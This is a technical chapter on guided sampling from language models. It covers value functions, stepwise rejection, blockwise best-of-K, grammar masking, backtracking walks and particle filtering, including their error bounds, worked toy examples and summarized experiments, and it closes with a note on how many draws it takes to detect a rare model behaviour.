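The methods so far choose among complete responses, so a single bad step can ruin an otherwise good draw. A program can instead choose among continuations as it generates the text, keeping the part that is already good. If it can accurately predict how each partial response will turn out, the number of draws can grow linearly with the response's length instead of exponentially.

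Rohatgi and colleagues use a test case in which a base model writes 100 letters, each equally likely to be a, b or c, and a constraint forbids c. A response passes with probability (2/3)^100, so the target, the base model conditioned on passing, has a KL divergence of 100 ln 1.5 ≈ 40.5 nats from the base model. Rejecting whole responses takes 1.5^100 ≈ 4 × 10^17 responses on average, because all 100 letters must pass in the same response. A program that checks each letter as it is written, and redraws only that letter if it is a c, takes an average of 1.5 draws per letter, or 150 in total.

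Both procedures return every string of a's and b's with equal probability, so the output of each is 40.5 nats from the base model. The step-by-step procedure needs fewer draws because it keeps the letters it has accepted, which is also why the minimum of C∞ complete draws doesn't apply to it. Detecting failures early is not enough without keeping those letters. A sampler that starts again from the beginning at the first c draws only about three letters per attempt, but it still needs 4 × 10^17 attempts.

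### The value function

Checking for a c is enough in this example because all prefixes of the same length without a c have the same chance of success. In general, some permitted steps lead to better endings than others. The value function measures this:

V(y_≤h) = E_π_ref[τ(y) | y_≤h]

Here y_≤h is the response up to and including step h, and τ(y) is the final weight, which is exp(r(y)/β) for a graded reward and b(y) for a hard constraint. The average is over completions sampled from the base model. V equals Z before the first step and τ(y) after the last. In the three-letter example, V is (2/3)^(100−h) for a prefix without a c and 0 for any other.

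To sample from the target, choose each step with probability

π_ref(y_h | y_<h) V(y_≤h) / V(y_<h)

These probabilities sum to one because V(y_<h) is the average of V(y_≤h) over the base model's next step. Multiplying them over all steps gives the probability of the whole response. The base probabilities multiply to π_ref(y). In the product of the value ratios, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the last value, τ(y), divided by the first, Z. The response therefore has probability π_ref(y) τ(y)/Z = π*(y), so sampling this way draws exactly from π*.

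The value function averages the weight exp(r/β), and averaging the reward r instead gives a different sampler. Suppose one next token always leads to a reward of 0.5, and another leads to 0 or 1 with equal chance. Both have an expected reward of 0.5, but at 1/β = 5 their values are e^2.5 ≈ 12 and (1 + e^5)/2 ≈ 75. If the two tokens are equally likely under the base model, the riskier one has a probability of 86% under the target. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses the expected reward, and multiplies each token's base probability by the exponential of a multiple of that expectation. The paper proves that this rule is optimal for a token-by-token objective, which is more restrictive than the objective J for whole responses.

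### The number of draws per step

With a small vocabulary, a program can compute the value of every possible next token and sample directly, which takes 300 evaluations in the three-letter example. With a large vocabulary, or when each step is a whole sentence, it can use rejection sampling, drawing a step from the base model and accepting it with probability V(y_≤h)/V_max, where V_max is the highest value any next step can reach from the current prefix. This takes V_max/V(y_<h) draws on average, which is the largest density ratio for that step. The per-step coverage C_act is the maximum of these ratios over all steps and prefixes, so a response of H steps takes at most C_act × H draws on average.

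The density ratio of a complete response is the product of its step ratios, so C∞ can be as large as C_act^H. C_act can sometimes exceed C∞, although Rohatgi and colleagues also state that it never does. Suppose a base model writes five random bits and the constraint requires at least one 0. Since 31 of the 32 strings pass, C∞ is about 1.03. But after 1111, the target must write a 0, which the base model does only half the time, so C_act is 2.

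Step-by-step sampling still needs no more sampling on average than whole-response rejection, provided the sampler has V_max at each prefix. Under the target, the prefix y_<h has probability π_ref(y_<h) V(y_<h)/Z, and the next step takes V_max/V(y_<h) draws on average. The factors V(y_<h) cancel when we average over prefixes, so step h takes E_π_ref[V_max]/Z draws on average, which is at most C∞.

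The saving depends on spreading the divergence over many steps. If the three-letter sampler works in blocks and rejects any block that contains a c, longer blocks quickly become expensive:

| Letters per step | Draws per step | Letters drawn in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 150 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 759 |
| 10 | 58 | 5,767 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 333,000 |
| 100 | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^19 |

A budget for step-by-step sampling should also count evaluations of the value function. Once the base model has computed its next-token probabilities, redrawing a token takes almost no compute, but the value function has to score each candidate. When a step is a sentence, the base model also has to generate a new sentence for every redraw.

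### Setting the acceptance threshold at each step

The acceptance test must use the highest value reachable from the current prefix. If the three-letter sampler instead uses the highest value anywhere, which is 1, it accepts a first letter of a or b with probability (2/3)^99. The first letter alone then takes 4 × 10^17 draws, which is also the number of complete responses that whole-response rejection needs.

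If V_max is unknown, the program has to estimate a suitable threshold. The general-purpose version by Rohatgi and colleagues first estimates the average value of the next step from a batch of draws. For a total error of 1% in the three-letter example, this version needs about 26,000 letter draws instead of 150.

Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, learn a threshold for each partial response instead. Write v for the logarithm of the value of a proposed step. The sampler accepts the step with probability min(1, exp(v − b − τ₀)), where b is a prediction of v from the current prefix and τ₀ is a safety margin. Steps that exceed the threshold b + τ₀ are always accepted, so they appear less often than they should, as with a clipped reward. The user chooses the largest share δ of proposed steps that may exceed it, and a standard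 tail bound, the Chernoff bound, gives the margin:

τ₀ = (1/λ) [log(1/δ) + log E exp(λ(v − b))]

The training procedure fits the free parameter λ together with b. If v is normally distributed around b with standard deviation σ, the smallest margin is σ √(2 log(1/δ)).

The error of the whole response is at most the sum of the errors at each step, so δ has to be small compared with 1/H. For example, with H = 100, σ = 0.2 and no error in fitting the threshold, setting δ = 0.001 requires about 2.1 draws per step, but the bound on the total-variation error is about 0.9, which is nearly useless. Setting δ = 10⁻⁵ lowers the bound to about 0.014 and requires about 2.6 draws per step, only about a quarter more.

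Madhow and colleagues tested the method on diffusion models, which refine a whole output over many passes instead of writing it from left to right. On a two-dimensional toy problem where about one base-model output in 1,000 earned the reward, their sampler closely matched step-by-step rejection with a single global threshold. It used 5.5 times the compute the base model needs for one unguided output, compared with 69 times for step-by-step rejection.

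They also asked LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, for a three-sentence story whose sentences began with A, B and C, with a third of a point for each correct letter:

| Method | Average reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.766 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.893 | 2.00 |
| Learned thresholds, β = 0.1 | 0.917 | 1.59 |
| Global threshold, β = 0.1 | 0.923 | 12.60 |

The learned thresholds removed most of the sampling cost of step-by-step rejection. They saved little over best-of-2, and the cost column excludes the value network and its training. The base model was already good at this task, so the experiment doesn't show what happens at a large KL divergence.

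### Blockwise best-of-K

Mudgal and colleagues also combine step-by-step guidance with best-of-n. Their method draws K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest estimated value, and repeats until the response is complete. It generates as many tokens as best-of-K on whole responses, but the user can see the first block after M tokens instead of waiting for K complete responses.

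Given the text so far, each choice is an ordinary best-of-K, so it adds at most log K − (K − 1)/K nats. By the chain rule, a response of B blocks satisfies

KL(π_block ‖ π_ref) ≤ B [log K − (K − 1)/K]

With K = 4 and 20 blocks, the bound is 20 × 0.636 ≈ 12.7 nats, and the method generates about as many tokens as four full responses. Whole-response best-of-n would need n of about 900,000 to reach that KL divergence.

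The reward gained at a given KL divergence depends on the problem. Suppose the reward is the sum of 20 independent, normally distributed block scores. Blockwise best-of-4 then raises it by 4.6 standard deviations, compared with about 4.8 for whole-response best-of-900,000 and 5.0 for the exponential tilt at 12.7 nats. Now suppose that only the last block affects the reward, but the scorer also ranks the earlier blocks by irrelevant differences in style. Blockwise best-of-4 can still move the output distribution 12.7 nats from the base model, but the reward rises by only 1.03 standard deviations, the same as for best-of-4 on the last block alone.

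Moving 12.7 nats is also of little use if the target is much further away. In the three-letter example with blocks of five letters, there is a 43% chance that at least one of four candidate blocks contains no c's, so all 20 blocks pass with probability 5 × 10⁻⁸. Whole-response best-of-900,000 succeeds with probability about 2 × 10⁻¹², so neither method is usable here. Raising K from 4 to 43 gives blockwise selection a 95% chance of success, but requires generating as much text as 43 full responses.

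Mudgal and colleagues found more modest savings in experiments with small PaLM 2 models. With response length as the reward, blockwise selection with K = 6 matched best-of-50 in both length and KL divergence. For these settings, the two formulas give equal divergences when a response has about three blocks. Blockwise selection also improved on the base model in helpfulness and harmlessness and in summary quality, but it did not match best-of-K at the same KL divergence. Smaller blocks generally gave a worse tradeoff. The plots use the upper bound for the blockwise divergence, so part of the gap may come from overstating that divergence. Mudgal and colleagues considered only divergences below 10 nats because they expected selection at larger divergences to exploit errors in the reward.

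They also started from a fine-tuned model about 2.5 nats from the original. Blockwise selection with K = 8 added another 2.5 nats and gave a result similar to using K = 32 on the original model.

### Masking forbidden tokens is not enough

Many programs that produce structured text, such as database queries, use a simpler form of guidance. A parser identifies which next tokens could still lead to a valid output, and the program sets the probability of all others to zero. This masking guarantees that a finished output is valid, but it generally changes the relative probabilities of valid outputs, because it assigns every permitted token a value of 1 regardless of its true value.

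*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A base model writes five random bits, and the grammar accepts only 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. Each of these 17 valid strings should have probability 1/17. The grammar permits either first bit, so a masked model chooses each half the time. After a 0, it can write only more zeros, so it returns 00000 half the time. The correct value is 1/16 for a first bit of 0, since the base model completes it validly once in 16 times, and 1 for a first bit of 1.

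Whole-response rejection would solve this problem exactly with 1.9 draws on average. Masking is exact in the three-letter example because all permitted letters have equal values. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) notes that exact conditioning requires the probability of eventual success after each candidate token. *GrammarRL* (2026) says that computing this is generally impractical.

The distortion may not matter when any valid output will do. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives proofs and working code as cases where one good output is enough. A developer who needs the target's proportions can weight each masked output by the product, over all steps, of the base probability that the mask leaves in place. This product is proportional to the density ratio of the target to the masked model, and it equals 1/16 for 00000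 and 1 for the other valid strings. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* uses weights for this kind of correction. It also avoids checking the whole vocabulary at each step by testing only the tokens that the sampler draws. The number of checks grows with the KL divergence between the unconstrained and constrained distributions.

Another option is to estimate the missing values. Özgü and colleagues train a small model to predict, from the parser's state and the next token, whether the base model will finish with a valid output. For each grammar, they draw the training data from 1,000 unconstrained completions. On grammars for bit-vector expressions and database queries, the KL divergence from the desired distribution with the correction was on average between a fifth and a quarter of masking's, and generation took at most 1.25 times as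 long. However, the method needs some valid examples, and 1,000 completions may contain none if the base model rarely satisfies the constraint.

### Where the cost has gone

Step-by-step sampling takes little compute only if the value function takes little compute to evaluate. In the three-letter example, a formula gives the value. Suppose instead a program has to estimate the value after the first letter by completing the response many times and counting how many completions pass. Each completion passes with probability (2/3)^99, or about once in 2.7 × 10^17 attempts. Estimating the value this way takes nearly as much compute as whole-response rejection.

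A program can do better if information about one prefix also applies to others. It can first estimate values near the end, where completions are short, and then work backwards, because each value is the average of the values one step later. Mudgal and colleagues train one of their scorers using this relation, applied to expected reward. The computation used for training is then spread over all later responses.

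For some problems, no method is fast without a check on partial responses. Botta and colleagues construct one in which the base model contains a hidden password. The model generates D − 1 random bits, then a final bit that makes the number of 1s even if the first D − 1 bits are the password and odd otherwise. The task is to produce a string with an even number of 1s that the base model could have generated. Only one such string exists, and a query with any other prefix of D − 1 bits rules out only that prefix. They state a lower bound of 2^(D−1) queries on average. The constant is slightly too high, since trying the prefixes in random order takes half as many queries, but the growth is exponential. For D = 50, half of 2^49 is about 3 × 10^14 queries.

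This lower bound is stronger than the earlier one of C∞ draws because it holds even when the algorithm can sample the next bit after any prefix, instead of drawing complete responses. The target is a single string with base probability 2^−(D−1), so exp(KL) is 2^(D−1), and no algorithm can solve the task with far fewer draws than that. A perfect test of whether a prefix can still succeed reduces the number to about 2D. A yes-or-no test is enough here because there is only one valid string.

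The obstacle can also be computational. In another construction by Botta and colleagues, the task is to choose items whose weights add up to a given total, a version of the knapsack problem. Checking an answer is easy, and the base model can be as simple as a series of fair coin flips, but finding an answer is NP-hard. With an exact value function, one could solve the problem one item at a time, so computing that function must be at least as hard.

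*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) proves a similar bound for sampling. The bound applies to responses of T steps, where each partial response has a score that changes by a factor of at most L per step. Any algorithm that guarantees a total-variation error of at most 1/3 on all such problems takes time at least on the order of L^(2T/3), which is about 10^20 for L = 2 and T = 100. Zhu and Lu describe this as a bound without intermediate guidance, although the algorithm may look up the scores of partial responses. Those scores need not predict the final outcome. In the proof, more than half of the target's probability depends on a hidden sequence of choices, which the algorithm can find only by trying a large share of the possibilities.

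Rohatgi and colleagues likewise report that any sampler that doesn't check partial responses must take about as long as rejection sampling on whole responses. All these results concern the hardest problems in a class. Accurate forecasts may take little computation for a grammar or a length limit, but for a proof or a long program they usually have to come from a learned estimate, whose errors can build up over the steps.

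## Guiding generation with an inaccurate value estimate

Sampling step by step is exact if the program has the value function V. In practice it has only an estimate V̂, usually a network trained on completions from the base model, and small errors in V̂ can add up over a long response. A program can limit this buildup by deleting steps it has already written, or by extending many partial responses in parallel. Both methods need more computation than exact guidance, but under suitable conditions the computation grows polynomially in the number of steps H instead of exponentially.

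### How small errors compound

Rohatgi and colleagues demonstrate the problem in the three-letter example, where the target is uniform over strings of a's and b's. Suppose V̂ is correct except that it is 10% too high whenever the last letter is an a. The sampler then writes an a with probability 1.1/2.1 ≈ 0.524 instead of 0.5. The total-variation error grows with length, from 0.19 for 100 letters to 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000.

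In this example, a relative error of ε gives a total-variation error of about 0.2 ε√H while that value is well below 1. The surplus of a's grows in proportion to H, while the random variation in their number grows only as √H, so the surplus eventually exceeds this variation.

With an estimate, the intermediate values no longer cancel when we multiply the step probabilities. Write A(y_<h) for the average of V̂(y_≤h) over the base model's next step. If V̂ is exact for complete responses, the sampler returns y with probability proportional to

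π*(y) × Π_h V̂(y_<h)/A(y_<h)

With the exact value function, every factor equals 1. In the example, the factors are about 1.05 after an a and 0.95 after a b, so a response with 60 a's becomes about 6.7 times as likely as one with 40.

The factors also equal 1 if V̂ is the exact value function for some other final weight. The sampler then samples from the wrong distribution, but the error does not grow with sequence length. The ratio of a fine-tuned model's probabilities to the base model's is one such estimate. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest this is why value functions learned implicitly seem to guide single steps better than those learned by regression.

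An estimate can also be close to the true value everywhere and still give no guidance. In their other counterexample, the base model generates H random bits, the reward is the share of 1s, and β = 1/H. Each 1 multiplies a response's weight by e, so each bit is 1 with probability 0.73 under the target distribution. Suppose V̂ lags one step behind, so that V̂(y_≤h) = V(y_<h). This estimate is always within a factor of two of V, but it is the same whether the newest bit is 0 or 1. The sampler therefore generates uniform random bits, as the base model does. For 100 bits, the KL divergence of its output from the target is 12 nats.

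### A walk that can delete steps

The late estimate does contain information about the previous bit, which a program could use if it were able to go back. The algorithm VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking) adds this ability. From a partial response y_≤h, the program chooses among the following moves with probabilities proportional to their weights:

- delete the last step, with weight V̂(y_≤h);
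- append a step a, with weight π_ref(a | y_≤h) V̂(y_≤h, a).

The program can only add a step to an empty response and can only remove the last step from a complete one. At each move it also stays put with probability 1/2, because otherwise the walk would alternate between even and odd lengths. After a fixed number of moves, it returns the current response if it is complete and starts again if not.

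In the late-estimate example, the program appends a bit 59% of the time after writing a 1, but only 35% of the time after a 0. It therefore deletes 0s more often than 1s, even though it writes both equally often.

In the long run, the walk visits complete responses in exactly the target's proportions, even if V̂ is wrong on partial responses, as long as V̂ equals the true final weight τ on complete ones. To show this, we give the link between y_<h and y_≤h the weight π_ref(y_≤h) V̂(y_≤h). Each move above then follows a link with probability proportional to its weight, and a random walk with this property spends time at each point in proportion to the total weight of the links there. A complete response y has only one link, with weight π_ref(y) τ(y), which is proportional to π*(y).

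Errors in V̂ affect how long the walk takes. Even with the exact value function, the walk is equally likely to append or delete in the middle of a response, so it takes H² moves on average to first complete one, or 10,000 for H = 100, not counting pauses. In the long run, it spends only 1/(2H) of its time at complete responses.

The main guarantee assumes that V̂ is within a factor 1 + ε of V for every partial response. Under this assumption, a walk of order H²(1 + ε)⁴ log(1/δ) moves, up to logarithmic factors, ends at a complete response with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). The distribution of these complete responses is within total-variation distance δ of the target. Restarting until the walk ends at a complete response raises the total number of moves to order H³, though Rohatgi and colleagues note that longer pauses at complete responses bring it back to H². Each move takes either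 one evaluation per possible next token or about C_act draws, where C_act is the per-step coverage.

Learned estimates seldom meet a condition that must hold for every partial response. A weaker condition requires only that V̂/V and V/V̂ each average at most 1 + ε over partial responses from the target, but it gives a much weaker guarantee. Under this guarantee, for H = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, typical target responses may be up to 192,000 times less likely in the output than under the target, after about 10^16 moves (not counting constant and logarithmic factors).

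As with reward models, accuracy on the base model's own responses is not enough. Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee useful samples if the relative error of V̂ is small only on average over base-model responses. A small mean squared error in log V̂ is not enough either. Fitting V̂ by regression on base-model completions therefore does not guarantee useful samples when the target is far from the base model.

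The experiments compare VGB with ordinary step-by-step sampling using the same estimate. In the three-letter task with trained estimates, VGB's output was closer to the target, and its advantage grew with length. In a harder test, the small model Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the target's distribution of test-case lengths better, with an error of 70 compared with 92 (standard errors 8 and 7). The two methods' test cases were about equally varied and contained about the same types of object. The improvements mostly required extra computation. The practical version of VGB also stops at the first complete response, which can bias the output.

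Unlike step-by-step sampling, VGB also needs V̂ to be on the right scale at every length. Suppose that in the three-letter example V̂ is 1 for every string without a c, as in masking. Step-by-step sampling is still exact, but VGB deletes a letter with probability 0.6 and appends one with probability 0.4, so it needs about 5 × 10^18 moves to complete 100 letters. Multiplying V̂ by 2/3 for each letter still to come solves this. Rohatgi and colleagues used the same correction with an adjustable factor to write English sentences without the letter "e". A language model rated VGB's sentences more coherent than those from masking over a broad range of factors.

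### Particle filtering

VGB's moves must follow one another, so a user may wait a long time. Particle filtering does most of its work in parallel. In its standard form, the program keeps N partial responses, called particles:

1. Start with N empty responses of equal weight.
2. Choose N of the current particles at random, with replacement and in proportion to their weights.
3. Extend each chosen particle by one step from the base model, and give it the weight V̂(new)/V̂(old).
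4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the responses are complete, then return one in proportion to its weight.

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, bound the error of this method. At each length h, they compare the target's distribution over partial responses, which is proportional to π_ref V, with the one the estimate implies, which is proportional to π_ref V̂. C_χ² is the largest chi-squared divergence of the first from the second over all lengths. For one length,

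chi-squared divergence + 1 = E_π*[V̂/V] × E_π*[V/V̂]

Multiplying all estimates at one length by a constant changes nothing. If V̂ is 2.4 times too high for half of the target's partial responses and 2.4 times too low for the other half, the divergence is 1. The bound is

total-variation error ≤ √( H² C_act (C_χ² + 1) / N )

For H = 100, C_act = 2 and C_χ² = 1, an error of 0.1 requires N = 10,000 × 2 × 2 / 0.01 = 4 million particles. Whole-response rejection might need 2^100 ≈ 10^30 draws for the same target, but 4 million complete responses per output is still far too many for practical use. With 32 particles, a common choice in experiments, the bound on the error is 35, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1.

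Grouping tokens into blocks reduces H but can increase C_act. If each token can contribute a factor of 2 to C_act, blocks of two tokens halve the requirement to 2 million, while blocks of ten raise it to about 20 million.

The proof uses Ŵ, the product of V̂ for the empty response and the average particle weights from every step. The expected value of Ŵ is Z, the normalising constant of the target π*. If we average the outputs of many runs, weighting each by its Ŵ, we get exactly π*. The standard algorithm weights every run equally, which causes an error of at most E|Ŵ − Z|/(2Z).

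The program can instead accept a run with probability proportional to Ŵ, up to a cap, and start again if it rejects the run. If V̂ is within a factor κ of V everywhere, the required N is of order H κ⁴ C_act² log(κH/δ) for an error of δ. With κ = C_act = 2 and H = 100, reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.001 less than doubles this N but multiplies the standard bound by 10,000. The method needs a value for κ, which a developer can usually only guess.

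Golowich and colleagues prove that the collection of partial responses VGB visits has the same distribution as the particles in a variant of particle filtering where each particle independently has a random number of extensions. Deleting steps therefore carries out in sequence the same search that dropping particles carries out in parallel.

### How many particles are unavoidable

Standard particle filtering makes errors even with a perfect value function. In an example from Golowich and colleagues, the base model generates random bits and each 1 doubles a response's weight, so the target distribution produces a 1 with probability 2/3. With one particle, resampling has no effect, so the output is a base-model sample. With more particles, the weight of each 1 is divided by the total weight, which is higher when many particles have drawn a 1, and this slightly reduces the advantage of 1s.

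With 32 particles, each bit is a 1 with probability 0.662. This gives a total-variation error of 0.04 for 100 bits and 0.38 for 10,000. The error is of order √H/N, so the standard method needs at least on the order of √H particles. For 100 bits and an error of 0.1, about 13 particles are enough here, whereas the upper bound gives 1.3 million. The bound may therefore be far too pessimistic for a particular problem, and the best possible dependence on H is an open question.

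A modified version removes this error. It picks a particle at random, extends it with a base-model step, and accepts the extension with probability V̂(new)/(ηV̂(old)), where η is at least the largest ratio V̂(new)/V̂(old). It repeats this until it has accepted N particles. Its error is at most the sum over steps of the square root of the chi-squared divergence, divided by √N. This bound is zero when V̂ is exact, even with one particle. If V̂ is typically off by 1%, so that the divergence is about 0.0001, then 100 particles guarantee an error of at most 0.1 over 100 steps, compared with 2 million particles under the standard method's bound.

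The number of particles needed still depends somewhat on length for every method that chooses them without looking ahead. Golowich and colleagues prove that such methods need more than log H/(4 log log H) particles for some problems with C_act = 2, even if V̂ is always within a factor of e³ ≈ 20 of the truth. In these problems, V̂ doesn't show whether a choice was right until many steps later. The method can guess which option is right, or it can keep particles for both and have fewer left for later choices, which contain the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The result is mainly of theoretical interest, because the formula gives only about one particle for H = 10,000 and the proof covers only sufficiently large H.

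### Measuring the error of a single step

Zhu and Lu measure the quality of V̂ by its Bellman error, the smallest ε for which V̂(y_≤h) is always within a factor of 1 + ε of the average value of V̂ after one more base-model step. Mismatches between V̂ and this average distort step-by-step sampling. A developer can estimate the mismatch at a given partial response without knowing V, by sampling next steps from the base model and averaging V̂ over them, but no sample can establish the maximum over all partial responses.

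As in their bound without guidance, V̂ changes by a factor of at most L per step, which excludes hard constraints with dead ends, where V̂ falls to zero. The number of particles that guarantees a total-variation error of δ is then

N ≥ L⁶ H (1 + ε)^(6(H−1)) / (2δ)

Guiding generation with an inaccurate value estimate lowers their worst-case lower bound on time from order L^(2H/3) to order (1 + ε)^(2H/3). The table uses H = 100, L = 2 and δ = 0.1.

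| Bellman error ε | Largest possible factor between V̂ and V | Necessary time, (1 + ε)^(2H/3) | Sufficient particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 1.07 | 58,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 12 million |
| 0.1 | 14,000 | 570 | 10^29 |
| 0.5 | 4 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^11 | 10^109 |

For any fixed Bellman error ε, the running time of particle filtering grows exponentially with the number of steps H. If ε is of order 1/H, however, (1 + ε)^H stays bounded and the running time is of order L⁶H²/δ. An estimate that is good enough for 100 steps may therefore be useless for 1,000 steps unless its Bellman error is ten times smaller.

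The late estimate shows why these results are compatible with the guarantees for VGB and for particle filtering with a bounded C_χ², which allow a constant error at every length. Its Bellman error is 0.86, so the formula above gives more than 10^160 particles at H = 100. But its errors cancel from one step to the next, which keeps V̂ close to V, so C_χ² is only 0.21 and the bound of Golowich and colleagues gives 1.8 million. The exponential lower bound comes from estimates whose one-step errors are all in the same direction, as in the second column of the table. A Bellman error of order 1/H is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the amount of computation to be polynomial in H.

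For a single response guided step by step, Zhu and Lu bound the total-variation error by 2Hε, where H is the number of steps and ε is the Bellman error, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 over 100 steps requires ε to be at most 0.0005. They also correct this sampler with the Metropolis–Hastings method, without using particles. The corrected sampler generates one complete response with guidance, choosing each step from a pool of base-model candidates, and records how much the guidance distorted the response's probability. It then generates another response and switches to it with a probability that compensates for the two distortions.

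If ε is of order 1/H, the number of complete responses grows only as log(1/δ), whereas it grows as 1/δ for the particles. But the pools need on the order of H² candidates per step, so the total time is of order H³. As with VGB, this method is the better choice when the target error is small, unless a tight limit on waiting time makes particles preferable.

### Tests with language models

The quantities in these bounds are hard to measure in a real application because the target is unknown. Golowich and colleagues avoid this problem by using Qwen3-0.6B with one prompt as the base model and the same model with another prompt as the target. The exact value of a partial response is then the ratio of its probabilities under the two prompts, and they can sample from the target directly for comparison.

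One test used an exact V̂ and varied the target across 50 prompts, with 32 particles and 32-token texts. The sampling error rose with the KL divergence per token between the target and the base model. Another test used the same prompt for the target and the base model, with a V̂ that was misleading at the start of the text but correct by the end. Plain sampling would have been perfect in this test, so any error came from the guidance. Across 50 such estimates, the sampling error had a correlation of 0.81 with the KL divergence between the target and the distribution implied by V̂ halfway through the text. Increasing the number of particles from 2 to 128 reduced the error, and particle filtering consistently did better than best-of-n.

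These tests support the direction of the theory's prediction but not the size of its bound. They used KL divergence in place of per-step coverage, which was too large to compute, and chi-squared divergence, which was too noisy to estimate. The measure of sampling error could also understate the error, because it compares only average log-probabilities under the two prompts, which can be the same for different distributions. The researchers say that 32 particles were too few to bring the output distribution close to the target even in this simple setting.

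For maths problems, the base model was a small Qwen2.5 model and V̂ came from a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. The program extended the particles in blocks of 64 tokens on MATH500 (500 competition problems) and 128 tokens on AIME, a harder competition. It returned the final response with the highest score instead of sampling one with probability proportional to its weight. With 100 trials per problem, particle filtering with 32 particles was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of MATH500 problems, and better on most AIME problems. Earlier studies reported only averages, which could have hidden many problems where particle filtering reduced accuracy.

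The comparison holds the number of responses equal but not the compute. A MATH500 response could have up to 2,048 tokens, so particle filtering called the reward model about 32 times for each full-length response, while best-of-n called it once. Golowich and colleagues describe these calls as the main computational bottleneck. A fairer comparison would give best-of-n a larger n, so that both methods use the same compute.

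The accuracy of V̂ did not predict success on ten MATH500 problems. The researchers sharpened or flattened the reward model's scores and estimated the chi-squared divergence each time. Larger divergences often went with more correct answers, the opposite of what the bound suggests. The researchers suspect that sharper scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but also eliminate some kinds of correct solution. Removing those correct solutions raises the divergence from the target, but doesn't matter to a user who wants only one correct answer. The bounds are therefore useful when samples must match the target's proportions, but they are a poor guide to a maths solver's accuracy, which is better measured directly on held-out problems.

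### When stepwise methods escape exponential cost

All the guarantees assume that the target can be reached in small steps. If the target requires a token that the base model generates with probability one in a million at some position, a particle filter needs about a million particles to find it, however good V̂ is. A bounded C_act (or L) rules this out. Each method also has its own requirement for V̂. The last column shows how the total number of steps drawn or moves made grows, ignoring logarithmic factors.

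| Method | Requirement for V̂ | Growth with H |
|---|---|---|
| One response guided step by step | Bellman error well below 1/H | H |
| VGB | Within a constant factor of V, exact at the end | H² to H³ |
| Standard particle filtering | Bounded C_χ² | H³ |
| Particle filtering with restarts | Within a constant factor of V, exact at the end | H² |
| Guided responses with Metropolis–Hastings | Bellman error of order 1/H | H³ |

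The requirement fails when V̂ cannot distinguish good partial responses from bad ones until near the end. In the three-letter example, suppose V̂ is 1 for every partial response, including those with a c. It then implies the base model's distribution, and C_χ² + 1 is 1.5^99 ≈ 3 × 10^17. Particle filtering then has no advantage over rejecting whole responses. The same problem arises when a proof checker only accepts or rejects finished proofs, unless a learned estimate can distinguish good partial proofs from bad ones.

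### Recognising a collapsed particle set

A particle set has collapsed when nearly all its members descend from one or a few earlier partial responses. Golowich and colleagues mention that this can reduce the variety from which the program picks its final answer. The standard algorithm always loses some variety. Even with equal weights, choosing 32 particles with replacement keeps only about 20 of the originals, and it takes 62 steps on average for all 32 to have the same first step. Systematic resampling, which the maths experiments used, gives each particle a number of copies that differs from its expected number by less than one, so no particles are lost when the weights are equal.

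The most direct check is to record each particle's parent and count how many different ancestors the final set has at, say, a quarter and half of the full length. If 32 final responses have a single ancestor at the halfway point, they share the same first half, so they should not count as 32 independent samples in a vote or a frequency estimate. Getting independent samples requires separate runs.

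The weights show when a collapse begins. If v_i are the weights divided by their total, 1/Σv_i² is the effective number of particles, which ranges from 1 to N. A fall from 32 to 2 in one step means two particles will supply nearly all of the next generation. The program has to compute this number before copying the particles and record its lowest value. After a collapse, the survivors are near-copies with similar scores, so the effective number rises again and no longer reveals the collapse.

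Comparing Ŵ across runs provides a check on sampling error. If half the runs give a Ŵ three times as high as the other half and their average is close to Z, the total-variation error is at most 0.25. If Ŵ varies by orders of magnitude, a few runs found valuable branches that the others dropped. Stable values are less conclusive, because every run may have missed the same rare branch. Repeating the test with four times as many particles can reveal this. If the average of log Ŵ keeps rising, the smaller sets were losing part of the target.

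Adding particles helps if the effective number falls gradually. If it collapses at a particular step, the estimate there is probably too sharp or the base model rarely generates text that is likely under the target. Flattening V̂ at intermediate steps, while keeping the final weight exact, delays the choice among particles until more evidence is available. Drawing steps from a proposal closer to the target, and correcting the weights for the change, reduces C_act. Golowich and colleagues point out that much earlier work on particle filtering improves either the estimate or the proposal in this way.

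## Choosing how many samples to draw in search of a rare behaviour

Searching for a rare behaviour is like sampling under a hard constraint, except that the pass rate is unknown. If each draw shows the behaviour with probability p, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 3/p draws, which is the 3/Z rule for hard constraints with p as the pass rate Z. That is about 300,000 draws if p is 10⁻⁵ and 300 million if p is 10⁻⁸. An evaluator who draws 300,000 responses and finds nothing can't tell whether the behaviour is impossible or just too rare to show up in that many draws.

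### What a run without occurrences rules out

The same rule gives an upper limit on p. If p were above 3/n, a run of n draws would contain at least one occurrence more than 95% of the time. So if 10,000 draws contain no occurrence, p could still be as high as about 3 × 10⁻⁴. If users send the same prompt 100 million times, that limit allows 30,000 expected occurrences. Lowering the limit to one expected occurrence would take 300 million draws without an occurrence, three times the number of uses.

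If a behaviour appears in a response with probability p, the distribution of responses that show it has a KL divergence of −log p nats from the model's full distribution. Seeing no instance in 10,000 draws shows only that this divergence is at least 8.1 nats. It does not rule out a behaviour at 18.4 nats, which would still occur about once in 100 million uses.

A single occurrence also leaves the rate uncertain. If the behaviour occurs once in 10,000 draws, the 95% confidence interval for p runs from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. If it occurs ten times, the interval is proportionally narrower, from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³.

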